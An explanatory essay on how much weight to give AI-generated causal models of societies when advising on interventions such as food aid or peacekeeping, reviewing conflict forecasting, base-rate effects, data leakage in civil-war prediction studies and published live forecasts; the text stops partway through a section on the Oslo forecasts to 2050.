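# How far to trust AI-generated causal models of societies when advising on interventions

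## What an AI-generated causal model claims, and what trusting it involves

A causal model is a set of claims about which factors in a system change which others. Economists, epidemiologists and political scientists have built such models of societies by hand for decades. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write a causal model of a country's food markets or armed groups in minutes and attach a recommendation. A government or mediator deciding how much weight to give that recommendation should consider both the AI system and the subject. The subject matters because societies are hard to experiment on, and the people who intervene in them usually pick places where they already expect trouble.

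Suppose a ministry asks an AI system whether food aid will calm a tense border region. Most simply, the system could answer in prose that aid will lower food prices, cheaper food will ease anger at the government, and fewer young men will then join armed groups, though some of those groups may tax the convoys. Each of these is a causal claim, but none includes the size of the effect, so the ministry can't tell whether the harm from taxed convoys outweighs the benefit of cheaper food.

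The system can also draw the account as a causal graph, with a node for each factor (aid, prices, anger, recruitment, looting, violence) and an arrow for each direct effect. A missing arrow is also a claim. If there is no arrow from aid to looting, the graph implies that aid does not feed the fighters directly. A causal loop diagram adds a plus or minus sign to each arrow and marks where effects circle back, as when violence ruins the harvest, which raises prices, which brings more violence. The system can also write simulation code. A common type, the stock-flow model, keeps running totals (grain in store, fighters under arms) and has an equation for how fast each one fills or drains. Every arrow then needs a number, which someone has to justify.

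The newest form is the simulated population, in which many AI agents play the members of a society and a program adds up what they do. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) simulated the crowd at a university graduation ceremony with 12,278 agents. Emergency planners could move an exit or reword an announcement and see how the crowd responded. A language model generated a destination and a reason for each agent, and ordinary code then moved the agents. For the ministry, the agents would be farmers, traders and militiamen, and it would run the simulation once with aid and once without. But nobody would have written down how a militiaman responds to a food convoy. That causal claim would be somewhere inside the language model, with no arrow in a diagram that the ministry could check.

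This is one reason why Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) argue in *BEAMS*, a project that tests AI modelling tools, that AI advice on societal problems is irresponsible unless the system builds an explicit simulation model, which people can then analyse by established methods. They have a point, though a legible model can still be wrong. Other researchers ask for less trust. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) treats causal loop diagrams as aids to discussion rather than definitive accounts of how a system works, and Li and colleagues offer their simulated crowd as a way for planners to reason together, not as a predictive tool. A ministry deciding whether to send the trucks needs much more from a model than help with discussion.

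### Explaining, predicting and prescribing

Explaining, predicting and prescribing are separate abilities, and the US defence research agency DARPA tested each one separately in a programme that Naugle, Russell and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Ground Truth program*. An explanation of the region's violence is right if the model's causal arrows match the actual causes. A prediction is right if violence occurs where and when the forecaster expected it, and a prescription is right if the recommended action leaves the region better off than it would otherwise have been.

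*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) shows that even in simple statistics, a wrong model can predict better than the correct one. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of noise that no model can remove, the square of the bias (the error from having the wrong model), and the variance (the error from estimating the model on limited data). Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, but for prediction only the total matters. Dropping a real cause can therefore improve predictions when the data are too limited to estimate its effect well.

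Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, for example, tried to forecast the outbreak of conflict in places at peace from the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by each country's exports. Swings in these prices are central to recent research on the causes of conflict. The prices had some forecasting power, but much less than a model that used only the time since past violence. A ministry can't act on that second model, because it can't change when past violence ended.

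Prescription also requires an estimate of what the intervention would change. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Whether to carry an umbrella depends only on the chance of rain, since umbrellas don't affect the weather, while whether to pay for a rain dance depends on whether dances cause rain. Most policy choices involve both kinds of question. The value of food aid, for example, depends on how likely violence is and on how aid would change that likelihood.

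### Seeing peacekeepers and sending them

Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y among cases where they observe X. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if someone intervenes to set X. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) compares this "do" to running a randomised experiment on X. An interventional claim is about what would happen if an action were taken, compared with not taking it, so it needs P(Y | do(X)).

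The two can point in opposite directions. In an invented example, a country has 100 tense districts and 100 calm ones, and the UN sends most of its peacekeepers to the tense ones. The table shows how many districts had violence over the following year.

| | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Tense districts | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Calm districts | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
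| All districts | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

In the bottom row, P(violence | peacekeepers) is 0.50 and P(violence | no peacekeepers) is 0.32. Their presence is a useful warning sign, and a forecaster would be right to use it. Yet violence is rarer with peacekeepers in both kinds of district. To get the interventional figures, weight each kind of district by its share of the country, which is one half:

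- P(violence | do(peacekeepers)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35
- P(violence | do(no peacekeepers)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between taking the action and not taking it. Here it is therefore a fall of 15 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison showed a rise of 18.

The correction holds only if tension is the only thing that affects both where peacekeepers are sent and how much violence occurs. That assumption comes from the causal model, and nothing in the table can establish it. If an AI system draws the graph without an arrow from tension to deployment, the raw comparison looks fair, and the same data then support keeping the peacekeepers at home. Adjusting for tension can also mislead if officials measured it after the peacekeepers had arrived and calmed things down, because splitting the districts by tension would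 then hide part of their effect on violence.

Real deployments look much like the invented ones. *Research Design*, a chapter from a book on UN peacekeeping in Mali, maps troops against conflict events and finds that the UN deploys to the most violent parts of the country. Beber (2021), in *Do Peacekeepers Contain Conflict?*, reviews data from within missions and finds the same pattern more widely. Comparisons between whole countries strongly suggest that peacekeeping reduces conflict, but Beber calls the local evidence "relatively brittle and contingent". *Winning the Peace Locally* corrects statistically for non-random deployment and reports that fighting ended sooner where peacekeepers went, but that their effect on whether fighting starts is less clear. Peacekeeping is about as well studied as any remedy for war, so an AI system asked about food aid in one border region will often have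 less evidence to use.

A simulated population avoids this problem because the researcher decides who receives the intervention and can run the same situation twice. Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, count this as a core advantage of simulation. They also insist that the resulting estimate is "simulator-conditional". It holds for the simulated world, and for the real one only to the extent that the simulator responds to the intervention as real people would. Believable behaviour from the agents isn't enough to show that it does.

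### When acting pays

The ministry's decision comes down to a short rule. Let p be the risk of violence if nobody acts, L the harm if it comes, e the share of that harm that the action averts, and C the cost of acting, in the same units as L. Acting pays if

p × e × L > C.

If the risk of violence is 0.2 and the violence would kill 1,000 people, the expected toll is 200 deaths. If food aid averts 30% of the harm (e = 0.3), it saves 60 lives on average, and the ministry can compare that with what the money would do elsewhere. If armed groups seize the food and fight over it, e may be negative. At e = -0.1, the aid adds 20 deaths on average and would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.

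The forecast is the same in both cases and may be excellent, but the right advice is opposite because it depends on e, which the forecast gives no information about. A higher forecast risk doesn't settle the question either. At p = 0.4 the aid saves 120 people or kills 40, so getting the sign of e wrong does more harm when the forecast risk is higher.

Mueller and Rauh built nearly the same rule into their forecasting work. They assumed that an intervention costs $1 billion a month and that an outbreak does $100 billion of damage. Acting breaks even when the risk of an outbreak is C / (e × L). If one intervention in four succeeds, the break-even risk is 1 / (0.25 × 100), or 4%. If only one in twenty succeeds, it is 20%. When they applied a fuller cost calculation to their past forecasts, the best thresholds were similar, at 4.7% and nearly 20%. The lower threshold would have meant about 25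 interventions a month worldwide, and the higher one about 10.

The threshold changed with the value assumed for how well prevention works, which had to be assumed because good estimates are, according to the paper, hard to come by. The paper's set-up also rules out interventions that backfire. The chance of success can't fall below zero, and a mission to a country that would have stayed peaceful wastes money but does no harm. The rule as given here allows e to be negative but still uses one value for everyone, although the district at greatest risk may be the one where aid does least.

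### How forecasters measure accuracy

We at least have established ways to score p. They start from the base rate, which is how often an event happens across all comparable cases. Civil wars break out in roughly 2% of cases, according to VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, so a forecaster who always predicts peace is useless despite being right about 98% of the time.

Precision and recall avoid this problem. Recall is the share of true cases that a model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The model that VoxEU describes caught almost 90% of civil war outbreaks a year ahead, with false alarms in 20% of the peaceful cases. At those rates, in 1,000 cases with 20 outbreaks, it would catch about 18 outbreaks and raise 196 false alarms, so its precision would be about 8%.

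The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The AUC depends heavily on which cases are included. Mueller and Rauh's model based on past violence scored 0.92 across all countries and 0.53 in those that had been at peace for ten years.

The rule above requires a probability, not a ranking, and neither figure shows whether the probabilities are reliable. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the regions given a 20% risk, for example, about a fifth should see violence. Overconfidence is stating more certainty than one's record justifies. Forecasters discourage it by using proper scoring rules, which reward them, on average, for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

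The timing of a forecast also matters. A backtest checks a model against past data that its builders kept out of the fitting. Information from the test data can still reach the model, a problem called data leakage, and inflate its score. The score of a live forecast, published before anyone knows the outcome, is much harder to inflate. Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014), in *Predicting Local Violence*, came close to this standard in 242 Liberian communities. They fitted their models to violence in 2010, made forecasts for 2012, and only then collected the 2012 data. They correctly predicted up to 88% of the violence, but with many false alarms.

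### What conflict modelling can teach about AI advice

Conflict researchers have long attempted something like the ministry's request, and systematic data collection on wars goes back to the 1960s. Event records are now detailed enough that Mueller and Rauh could simulate forecasting conflict in over 190 countries, month by month from 2005 to 2020, using only what was available at each date. There are thousands of predictions to score, and some of the failures are public. There is also demand for such forecasts. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA (2022), had run pilots that released money ahead of predicted climate shocks and disease outbreaks, and its leaders asked whether the same could work for conflict. Its reviewers found that the field had momentum but the problem remained complex.

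This record is an incomplete guide to AI systems. Most of it concerns p, and researchers have scored very few claims about e because they can seldom observe what would have happened without the aid or the troops. Better AI doesn't remove that difficulty, though it may help people find and analyse the few cases where who got help depended on chance or a border.

A statistical conflict model is also fixed. Its builders can run it again on the same data and get the same answer, so its past score is evidence about its next forecast. An AI system may write a new causal model for each request, and small changes in set-up can matter. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) had language models turn written descriptions into causal loop diagrams. One of them, GLM-5, fell from 60% of tests passed to 34% when Leitch raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random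 its output is. Others scored about the same after the change, but GLM-5's drop is a reason to record the settings and test the exact system in use.

Backtests are also harder to trust, because a language model's training text may include the history of the war it is supposed to predict. That history is harder to hold out after training than a column of data.

The comparison could also underestimate AI. Mueller and Rauh's model reduced four million newspaper articles to 30 topics. A current language model can process the text of articles directly, along with field reports and the terms of a local truce, and its successor may be noticeably better within months. Older models' poor record on a task is therefore weak evidence that AI will fail at it, unless they failed because data were missing, which is a large part of the problem in predicting the effects of interventions.

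## Backtests of civil war and instability models

Political scientists usually study the outbreak of civil war with a table that has one row for each country in each year. The row for Bolivia in 1985, for example, lists the country's income per person, population, type of government and share of mountainous land. Researchers take most of these values from at least a year earlier, so that any war that began in the row's year can't have affected them. The last column holds a 1 if a civil war began that year and a 0 otherwise.

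They then fit a logistic regression to these country-years:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of onset, the x's are the factors, and the b's are weights. A computer chooses the weights that make the recorded history most likely. Since p / (1 − p) is the odds of war, raising a factor by one unit multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called an odds ratio.

For a long time, researchers judged such models mainly by whether each weight was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a weight so far from zero. Statistical significance is a poor guide to how well a model forecasts. Suppose half of 7,000 country-years share some trait, and war breaks out in 2% of the years with it and 1% of the years without it. That is 70 wars with the trait and 35 without, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. But a forecaster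 who raised an alarm for every country-year with the trait would predict 70 of the 105 wars and raise 3,430 false alarms.

*The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) showed that two of the best-known models of civil war predicted few or none of the onsets in their own data. The first model came from *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2002), which found that ethnically diverse countries were no more prone to civil war once income was taken into account. It stressed conditions that favour rebels, such as a weak state and rough terrain. The second came from *Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004), which stressed rebels' ability to finance themselves. Ward et al. counted any probability above 50% as a prediction of war. By that count, the Fearon–Laitin model predicted none of the 107 onsets in its data, and the Collier–Hoeffler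 model predicted 3 of 46, with five false alarms.

A 50% cutoff is harsh, though. Hardly any country at peace has an even chance of civil war in the coming year, so a well-calibrated model would almost never reach that cutoff, and acting can be worthwhile at a much lower risk. In *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013), Ward and a different group of colleagues tested the Fearon–Laitin model on data not used to fit it. The model predicted 2 of 33 onsets at the 50% cutoff. At a 10% cutoff it predicted 18, but with 244 false alarms. (*Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a Predictive Heuristics blog post on the same exercise, gives 15 and 245.) Either way, about one alarm in 15 was right.

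The blog post also explains that these models are so bad at timing because a factor that hardly changes can't be used to predict which year a conflict will start. For example, Bolivia is more mountainous than Paraguay, which may help to explain why one country has had more rebellions than another, but Bolivia was just as mountainous in its peaceful years.

### The Political Instability Task Force model

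The best-known model for forecasting instability came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to identify countries that would become unstable two years later. They defined instability as civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, and "adverse regime changes", such as the fall of a democracy or the collapse of a state. They counted 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9%. They had usable data from two years earlier for 117 of the episodes.

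Because there were so few onsets, they borrowed the case-control method that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. They matched each onset with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, they drew three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they had been in 1967. Region and period therefore couldn't explain the differences they found.

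After testing a long list of variables, they kept four:

- type of regime, in five categories
- infant mortality relative to the world average
- whether four or more neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority

The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases. Regime type contributed most to its predictions. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where elections are competitive but polarised blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all. The odds of instability in these regimes were about 37 times those in full autocracies, although the small number of cases made the 95% confidence interval wide, from 13.5 to 101.

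Goldstone and colleagues' model needed only four variables, although they had expected to need a complex one. They also tried neural networks, which did not do substantially better. A model using the Fearon–Laitin variables classified about 71% of the same cases correctly, and most of those variables were not statistically significant at a two-year lead. When the four-variable model used data from four years before the onset instead of two, its accuracy fell only to 75%. The small drop is reassuring about the model's stability, but it also suggests that the model was identifying fragile countries more than approaching crises.

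They also ran a global backtest, imagining an analyst who had the model in 1994, ranked every eligible country each year by its risk two years ahead, and re-estimated the weights as new data came in. Between 1995 and 2004, 21 stable countries became unstable, and the model had placed 18 of them in the riskiest fifth.

The test relied partly on hindsight. The analyst could use only weights estimated on earlier years, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables with data that ran to 2003. A real analyst in 1994 wouldn't have known which variables to pick. Four of the 21 onsets were missing from the data used to build the model. The model ranked three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are a very small sample.

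### What 80% accuracy means when wars are rare

The usefulness of a model with 80% accuracy, like the one VoxEU described, depends on the base rate. Suppose 160 countries are at peace, each with a 2% chance of onset a year. Suppose also that a model identifies 80% of onsets (its recall, or sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of the countries that stay at peace (its specificity).

- Onsets: 160 × 0.02 = 3.2, of which the model finds 0.8 × 3.2 ≈ 2.6.
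- Peaceful countries: 160 − 3.2 = 156.8, of which the model wrongly flags 0.2 × 156.8 ≈ 31.
- Precision: 2.6 / (2.6 + 31.4) ≈ 7.5%.

So about 12 of every 13 alarms are false. In general, with base rate π, sensitivity s and specificity c,

precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

To be right half the time at the same sensitivity and base rate, the model would need a specificity of about 98.4%.

The Task Force's own backtest matched this formula almost exactly. The riskiest fifth contained 18 onsets and 233 country-years that stayed stable, for a precision of 7.2%.

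This is easy to miss in the case-control sample, because a quarter of its cases are onsets. In that sample, nearly 60% of the model's alarms were correct, and Goldstone and colleagues report that 87% of the cases in the top tenth of risk went on to have an onset. In the worldwide backtest, the top tenth contained 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years, or about 11%. Both figures for the top tenth are correct, but only the 11% describes the conditions in which a ministry has to act. An AI system summarising this literature could easily quote the 87% instead.

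A precision of 7% can still be useful. Countries outside the top fifth had an onset in only 3 of 995 country-years, so a flagged country was more than 20 times as likely to become unstable as an unflagged one. That is a good reason to send an analyst or a diplomat, but a weaker reason to send troops. By the rule from the previous section, if acting averts a quarter of the harm of an onset, a government would have to act in about 56 flagged country-years to avert the equivalent of one crisis.

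### How the model aged

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the Task Force model on more recent data. They found that its predictive power had varied a great deal over time, peaking in 1995–2004, the decade of the original backtest, and that it did relatively poorly afterwards. They also found that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline, even though the uprisings struck autocracies and the model treats full autocracy as the safest kind of regime. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems.

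They conclude that the drivers of instability change. Some of the decline could also come from choosing the variables with data up to 2003, which would tend to make them predict better before that date than after it. But this can't explain the peak, because the model did worse in earlier decades that were also in the data.

Changes in how often instability occurs affect a model differently from changes in the causes of instability. Goldstone and colleagues counted 35 new episodes in 1965–74 but 17 in 1995–2003. If the base rate fell from 2% to 1%, the precision of a model with 80% sensitivity and specificity would fall from 7.5% to about 4%, even if every cause worked as before. A forecaster can correct for this by adjusting the base rate. But if factional politics no longer carries the same risk, the model's weights are wrong, and more data from the old period will only make the forecaster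 more confident in them.

An AI system that builds a causal model from published research will pick up many relationships that scholars estimated on data from the Cold War and the 1990s, so a ministry should ask for evidence that they still hold. It should also be wary of treating a good backtest as proof of a cause, a warning that Bowlsby and colleagues give about theories of instability. If factionalism predicted instability well in one decade and poorly in the next, either its effect depends on conditions that the model leaves out or it was never the cause.

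### The machine-learning advantage that disappeared

By the mid-2010s many researchers hoped that more flexible methods would predict better than regression, and *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) seemed to confirm it. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the data. Unlike an ordinary regression, it can detect effects that a factor has only within a narrow range or only alongside another factor. Using some 90 variables, Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.91 for the random forest, against 0.77 to 0.82 for three established regressions. They also reported that on new data the random forest predicted 9 of 20 civil war onsets, while the regressions predicted none. Other scholars soon cited the result as evidence for machine learning in conflict research.

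Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, compared the paper with its computer code and found that neither result held up. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. Researchers use it to choose a model's settings and to estimate its accuracy on new data. If they use a single round for both, the estimate is too high because they picked the settings that happened to suit those test parts. Muchlinski and colleagues had gone further and reported how well their best model fitted its own training data.

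To show how much damage this can do, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg invented 2,000 cases, 5% of them positive, and 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome, so no method could do better than guessing. Sound procedures scored an AUC close to 0.5, but the faulty ones scored far higher. One fault was discarding negative cases until the two classes were equal in size before splitting off the test sets. The test sets then contained a far higher share of positives than the real world does.

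When the civil war model was refitted on the years 1945–1989 and tested on 1990–2000, its area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.43 by the original procedure to 0.07. This measure is roughly the model's average precision at different levels of recall.

The model couldn't have made the 9 correct predictions out of 20, because the file of new cases lacked many of the variables the model needed. According to Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, the code instead drew 737 probabilities at random from the model's earlier output and attached them to the new cases.

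The journal's in-house replication, *Insufficiencies in Data Material* (Heuberger 2018), also found fault with the paper's materials. Muchlinski and colleagues published a reply with revised code. But Wang (2018), in a comment with the same title as the original paper, accepted the data as given and reported that two other machine-learning methods did even better, with an AUC of 0.94.

### How the answers leaked into the test

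The earlier critics missed a further error, which remained in the revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, identified it as data leakage, which they define as any false relationship between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data.

"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" searched for recent papers that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. It found 12 such papers. Four contained errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed a clear advantage for complex machine learning over logistic regression.

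In Muchlinski and colleagues' paper, the leak came from imputation, the process of filling in missing values. More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that used the training data, the test data and the outcomes of both. If a country's agricultural exports were missing for a year when war broke out, the program would fill in a value typical of countries at war, and the random forest would then use that value to "predict" war. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the recorded values of this variable overlapped heavily between war and peace, whereas the filled-in values separated cleanly. The leak helps a random forest more than a regression, because a random forest can isolate the narrow band that contains the filled-in peacetime values.

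Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), in *Do the robot*, didn't make this mistake themselves, but they used the dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, so their analysis had the same leakage. Wang used that dataset too, and also relied on ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the years, so a model may be trained on data from 1995 and tested on data from 1985. Kapoor and Narayanan call this temporal leakage, because a real forecaster never has data from the future.

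In the fourth case, Kaufman, Kraft and Sen used predictors that effectively measured the outcome itself, including counts of ongoing civil wars taken from other scholars' lists. Their model was right 99% of the time, but with those variables it had little left to predict. They were also predicting whether a war was under way, not whether one would start. Because wars tend to last, Kapoor and Narayanan found that repeating the previous year's answer was right 97.5% of the time.

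The table gives the scores before and after the leaks were fixed. The first three rows show AUC, and the last shows the share of cases the model got right.

| Study | Source of the leak | Best complex model, as reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Gaps filled using the test outcomes | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | The same filled-in data | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
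| Wang | The same filled-in data; shuffled years | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Predictors that recorded the outcome | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

When Kapoor and Narayanan also tested Wang's models only on later years, the best regression scored slightly higher, at 0.80 against 0.77. The regressions in these comparisons had decades-old designs, and their builders had meant them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

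Leakage affects many fields besides civil war research. The 2023 paper collected reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 30 fields and 648 papers. Reviewers had little chance of catching the civil war errors because none was visible in the text of the papers. A ministry that receives an AI-built model is in the same position unless it also gets the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 written questions about possible leaks, and they found that honest answers would have exposed all four.

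The corrected scores leave open whether machine learning can improve conflict forecasting. They come from yearly, country-level data with many gaps, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a test set with 95% of its values missing is far from desirable. The main limit was probably the small number of wars. With roughly a hundred onsets to learn from, a flexible method is unlikely to find much real structure that a regression would miss, and it can easily mistake noise for structure. A more capable AI system would face the same shortage if given the same table, and any new source of evidence it used would need its own check for data leakage.

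### Does theory improve forecasts?

Researchers in the same years also disputed whether forecasting war requires a theory of war. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) accepted that the most prominent theories had forecast badly, but argued that the right kind of theory would help. Their model followed how governments and their opponents escalate or back down, whereas older models described the characteristics of countries. They compared it with four models built more mechanically and reported that it beat them, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85, depending on whether the forecast covered one month or six. If they are right, the same understanding of war would serve both forecasting and causal modelling.

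Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reran the analysis and reached the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement is over whether to smooth the ROC curve, which plots the share of onsets found against the share of peaceful cases wrongly flagged as the forecaster lowers the cutoff. The AUC is the area under this curve. The raw curve rises one step for each onset. Blair and Sambanis had smoothed it, which means assuming a particular shape for the distributions of scores in war and peace cases. On the raw curves, several of the mechanical models beat the theoretical one. Beger and colleagues also reported that two of the comparison models were set up wrongly, and that Blair and Sambanis had scored their forecasts for early 2016 against wars in progress instead of new ones.

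Blair and Sambanis (2021) replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that the claim against their model was false, that the criticisms were misguided or inconsequential, and that the disagreement concerned only a minor technical question about smoothing.

If they are right that it all depends on smoothing, their own finding isn't very secure either. The test data contained only 11 onsets, so each step of the raw curve is nine percentage points of recall, and ranking one war slightly higher or lower can change the order of the models. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the AUC of 0.85. Even on the smoothed curves, they found no statistically significant difference between the theoretical model and its rivals. The fairest verdict is a tie, because eleven wars are too few to show whether theory helps. The dispute also doesn't settle whether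 a forecaster with a good causal account of escalation would do better given more cases.

### Hot spots and new outbreaks

Comparing places within a country provides more cases than comparing countries. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) studied Colombia and Indonesia because both have unusually detailed local records. They gathered two decades of data on violent events and hundreds of risk factors, then used a range of machine-learning methods to predict violence a year ahead. With records this detailed, annual data should have been able to support an early-warning system in these two countries if it could anywhere.

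The models reliably found the places where violence was high and persistent. Detailed histories of past violence predicted best, but using social and economic data instead worked nearly as well. The models were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations, and the researchers concluded that even in these favourable cases they were not good enough for a workable early-warning system.

A good overall score can hide this failure. In an invented country with 1,000 districts, 100 are chronically violent and have an 80% chance of violence each year, while the other 900 are quiet and have a 2% chance. A forecaster who knows only which districts are chronically violent will score an AUC of about 0.90. But in an average year, 18 of the 98 districts with violence will be normally quiet ones, and the forecaster can't tell which. Mueller and Rauh's model fits this pattern, since it did little better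 than guessing in countries with a decade of peace.

How useful a conflict model is depends on the decision. A ministry planning clinics or police reform for the next ten years can make good use of a reliable map of chronic violence, though its own officials could probably draw most of it. A mediator hoping to arrive before fighting starts needs warning of new conflicts. Forecasters have tried to improve timing with monthly updates and more recent event data, and systems such as VIEWS now publish their forecasts in advance.

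### Why risk factors aren't a list of levers

Changing a variable that predicts instability won't necessarily change the risk of instability. In the Task Force model, countries at the 75th percentile of infant mortality had between six and seven times the odds of instability of countries at the 25th. Infant mortality probably predicts well because it reflects many things at once, including poverty and a government's ability to deliver services. A vaccination campaign could cut infant deaths sharply without making the army more loyal or elections less bitter. The model's risk score would then fall whether or not the country had become safer.

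A variable's absence from the model is just as hard to interpret. Goldstone and colleagues tried measures of income, inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports, and none was significant once the model included the four chosen variables. That doesn't show that an economic collapse is harmless, because infant mortality already carries much of the information in income. And if poverty leads to war partly by damaging political institutions, a model that includes institutions will hide that part of poverty's effect. The researchers also dropped variables that were statistically significant but made no appreciable difference to accuracy. This is sensible for forecasting, but those variables might have been useful to a minister looking for something to change.

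Some predictors may be early symptoms of the instability they predict. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism takes account of low-level political violence, so the model might be predicting violence from earlier, milder violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of violence and protest, and the effect of regime type barely changed. That is good evidence against Vreeland's explanation. But something else, such as a struggle over who will succeed an ageing president, could still first polarise politics and then bring down the state. In that case, persuading the parties to tone down their rhetoric would change little.

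Forecasts still provide some evidence about causes. If a supposed cause of war is strong and common, including it in a model should improve the model's forecasts, and Goldstone and colleagues found it unsettling that so many of the factors in the literature did not. If an AI system favours a cause that has never improved a forecast, a ministry can reasonably ask it why. There may be a good reason, for example that the cause is hard to measure or that governments already respond to it.

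Goldstone and colleagues were hopeful about policy because political institutions may be easier to change than mountainous terrain or population size. But their odds ratio of 37 compares countries that already had different institutions, so it doesn't measure what would happen if a government changed its own. Goldstone and colleagues also warned that reform is often destabilising, because countries moving from autocracy to democracy frequently pass through partial democracy, and partial democracy with factionalism was the highest-risk category in the model.

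## Conflict forecasts published before the events

Publishing a forecast before anyone knows the outcome prevents most of the mistakes that spoiled the civil war backtests. The outcomes can't leak into the data because they don't exist yet. The forecaster also can't choose variables with hindsight, or try fifty versions of a model and publish only the one that fits.

A live forecast still needs a target precise enough to be proved wrong, a complete record that includes the failures, and a comparison with a simple rule. A one-year forecast also takes a year to score, and only a few new wars may start in that year, so luck affects the score more than in a backtest that covers decades.

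### Forecasts from explicit theories

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast political decisions since the early 1980s, for the CIA among others, with a model that treats each dispute as bargaining. An analyst lists everyone with a stake in the decision and assigns each of them numbers for the outcome they want, how much influence they have, and how much they care about the issue. The model calculates which players would gain by challenging others and which would do better to give way. It adjusts their positions and repeats the process until nobody has much left to gain, and the position that wins out is the forecast.

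This is a causal model in the full sense, since a mediator can change one of the numbers and run it again to see what a concession or a new ally might do. Its reputation, though, rests on its forecasts, which are usually said to be right about 90% of the time. That figure goes back to reviews by Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who used the method. Feder also found that the agency's analysts were right about as often without the model, but the model's forecasts were more detailed and hit the exact outcome about twice as often. The 90% therefore partly reflects how predictable the questions were and the skill of the analysts who supplied the numbers, as well as how good the model was. Outsiders can't check much of this because so many of the forecasts were secret. The record also doesn't cover what the model implied about actions that nobody took.

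Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, made a much broader forecast in a 2010 letter to *Nature*. He predicted that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe, peaking around 2020. The three pressures in his theory are falling living standards for ordinary people, too many people competing for too few elite positions, and a weakening state. A stress index multiplies measures of the three, so it is high only when none of them is low. In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev compared the forecast with counts of anti-government demonstrations and riots, which had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

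Turchin's 2010 letter forecast rising instability in Western countries, and the forecast came true, but this is only weak evidence for his theory. The countries share media, markets and political fashions, so they are closer to one case than to several. "Instability" could have meant riots, terrorism or civil war, and the letter didn't specify how large an increase would count as success. Unrest had to rise or fall, so someone with no theory had a fair chance of being right. Protest also grew that decade in many countries outside the West, which suggests that something other than Turchin's three pressures may have contributed.

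### The Oslo forecasts to 2050

In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published a probability of conflict for every country in every year up to 2050. Their model used poverty, education, population, ethnic composition, and past conflicts in the country and its neighbours. It estimated the chances that a war would start, continue or end, and the researchers combined these chances with projections of how the background factors would change.

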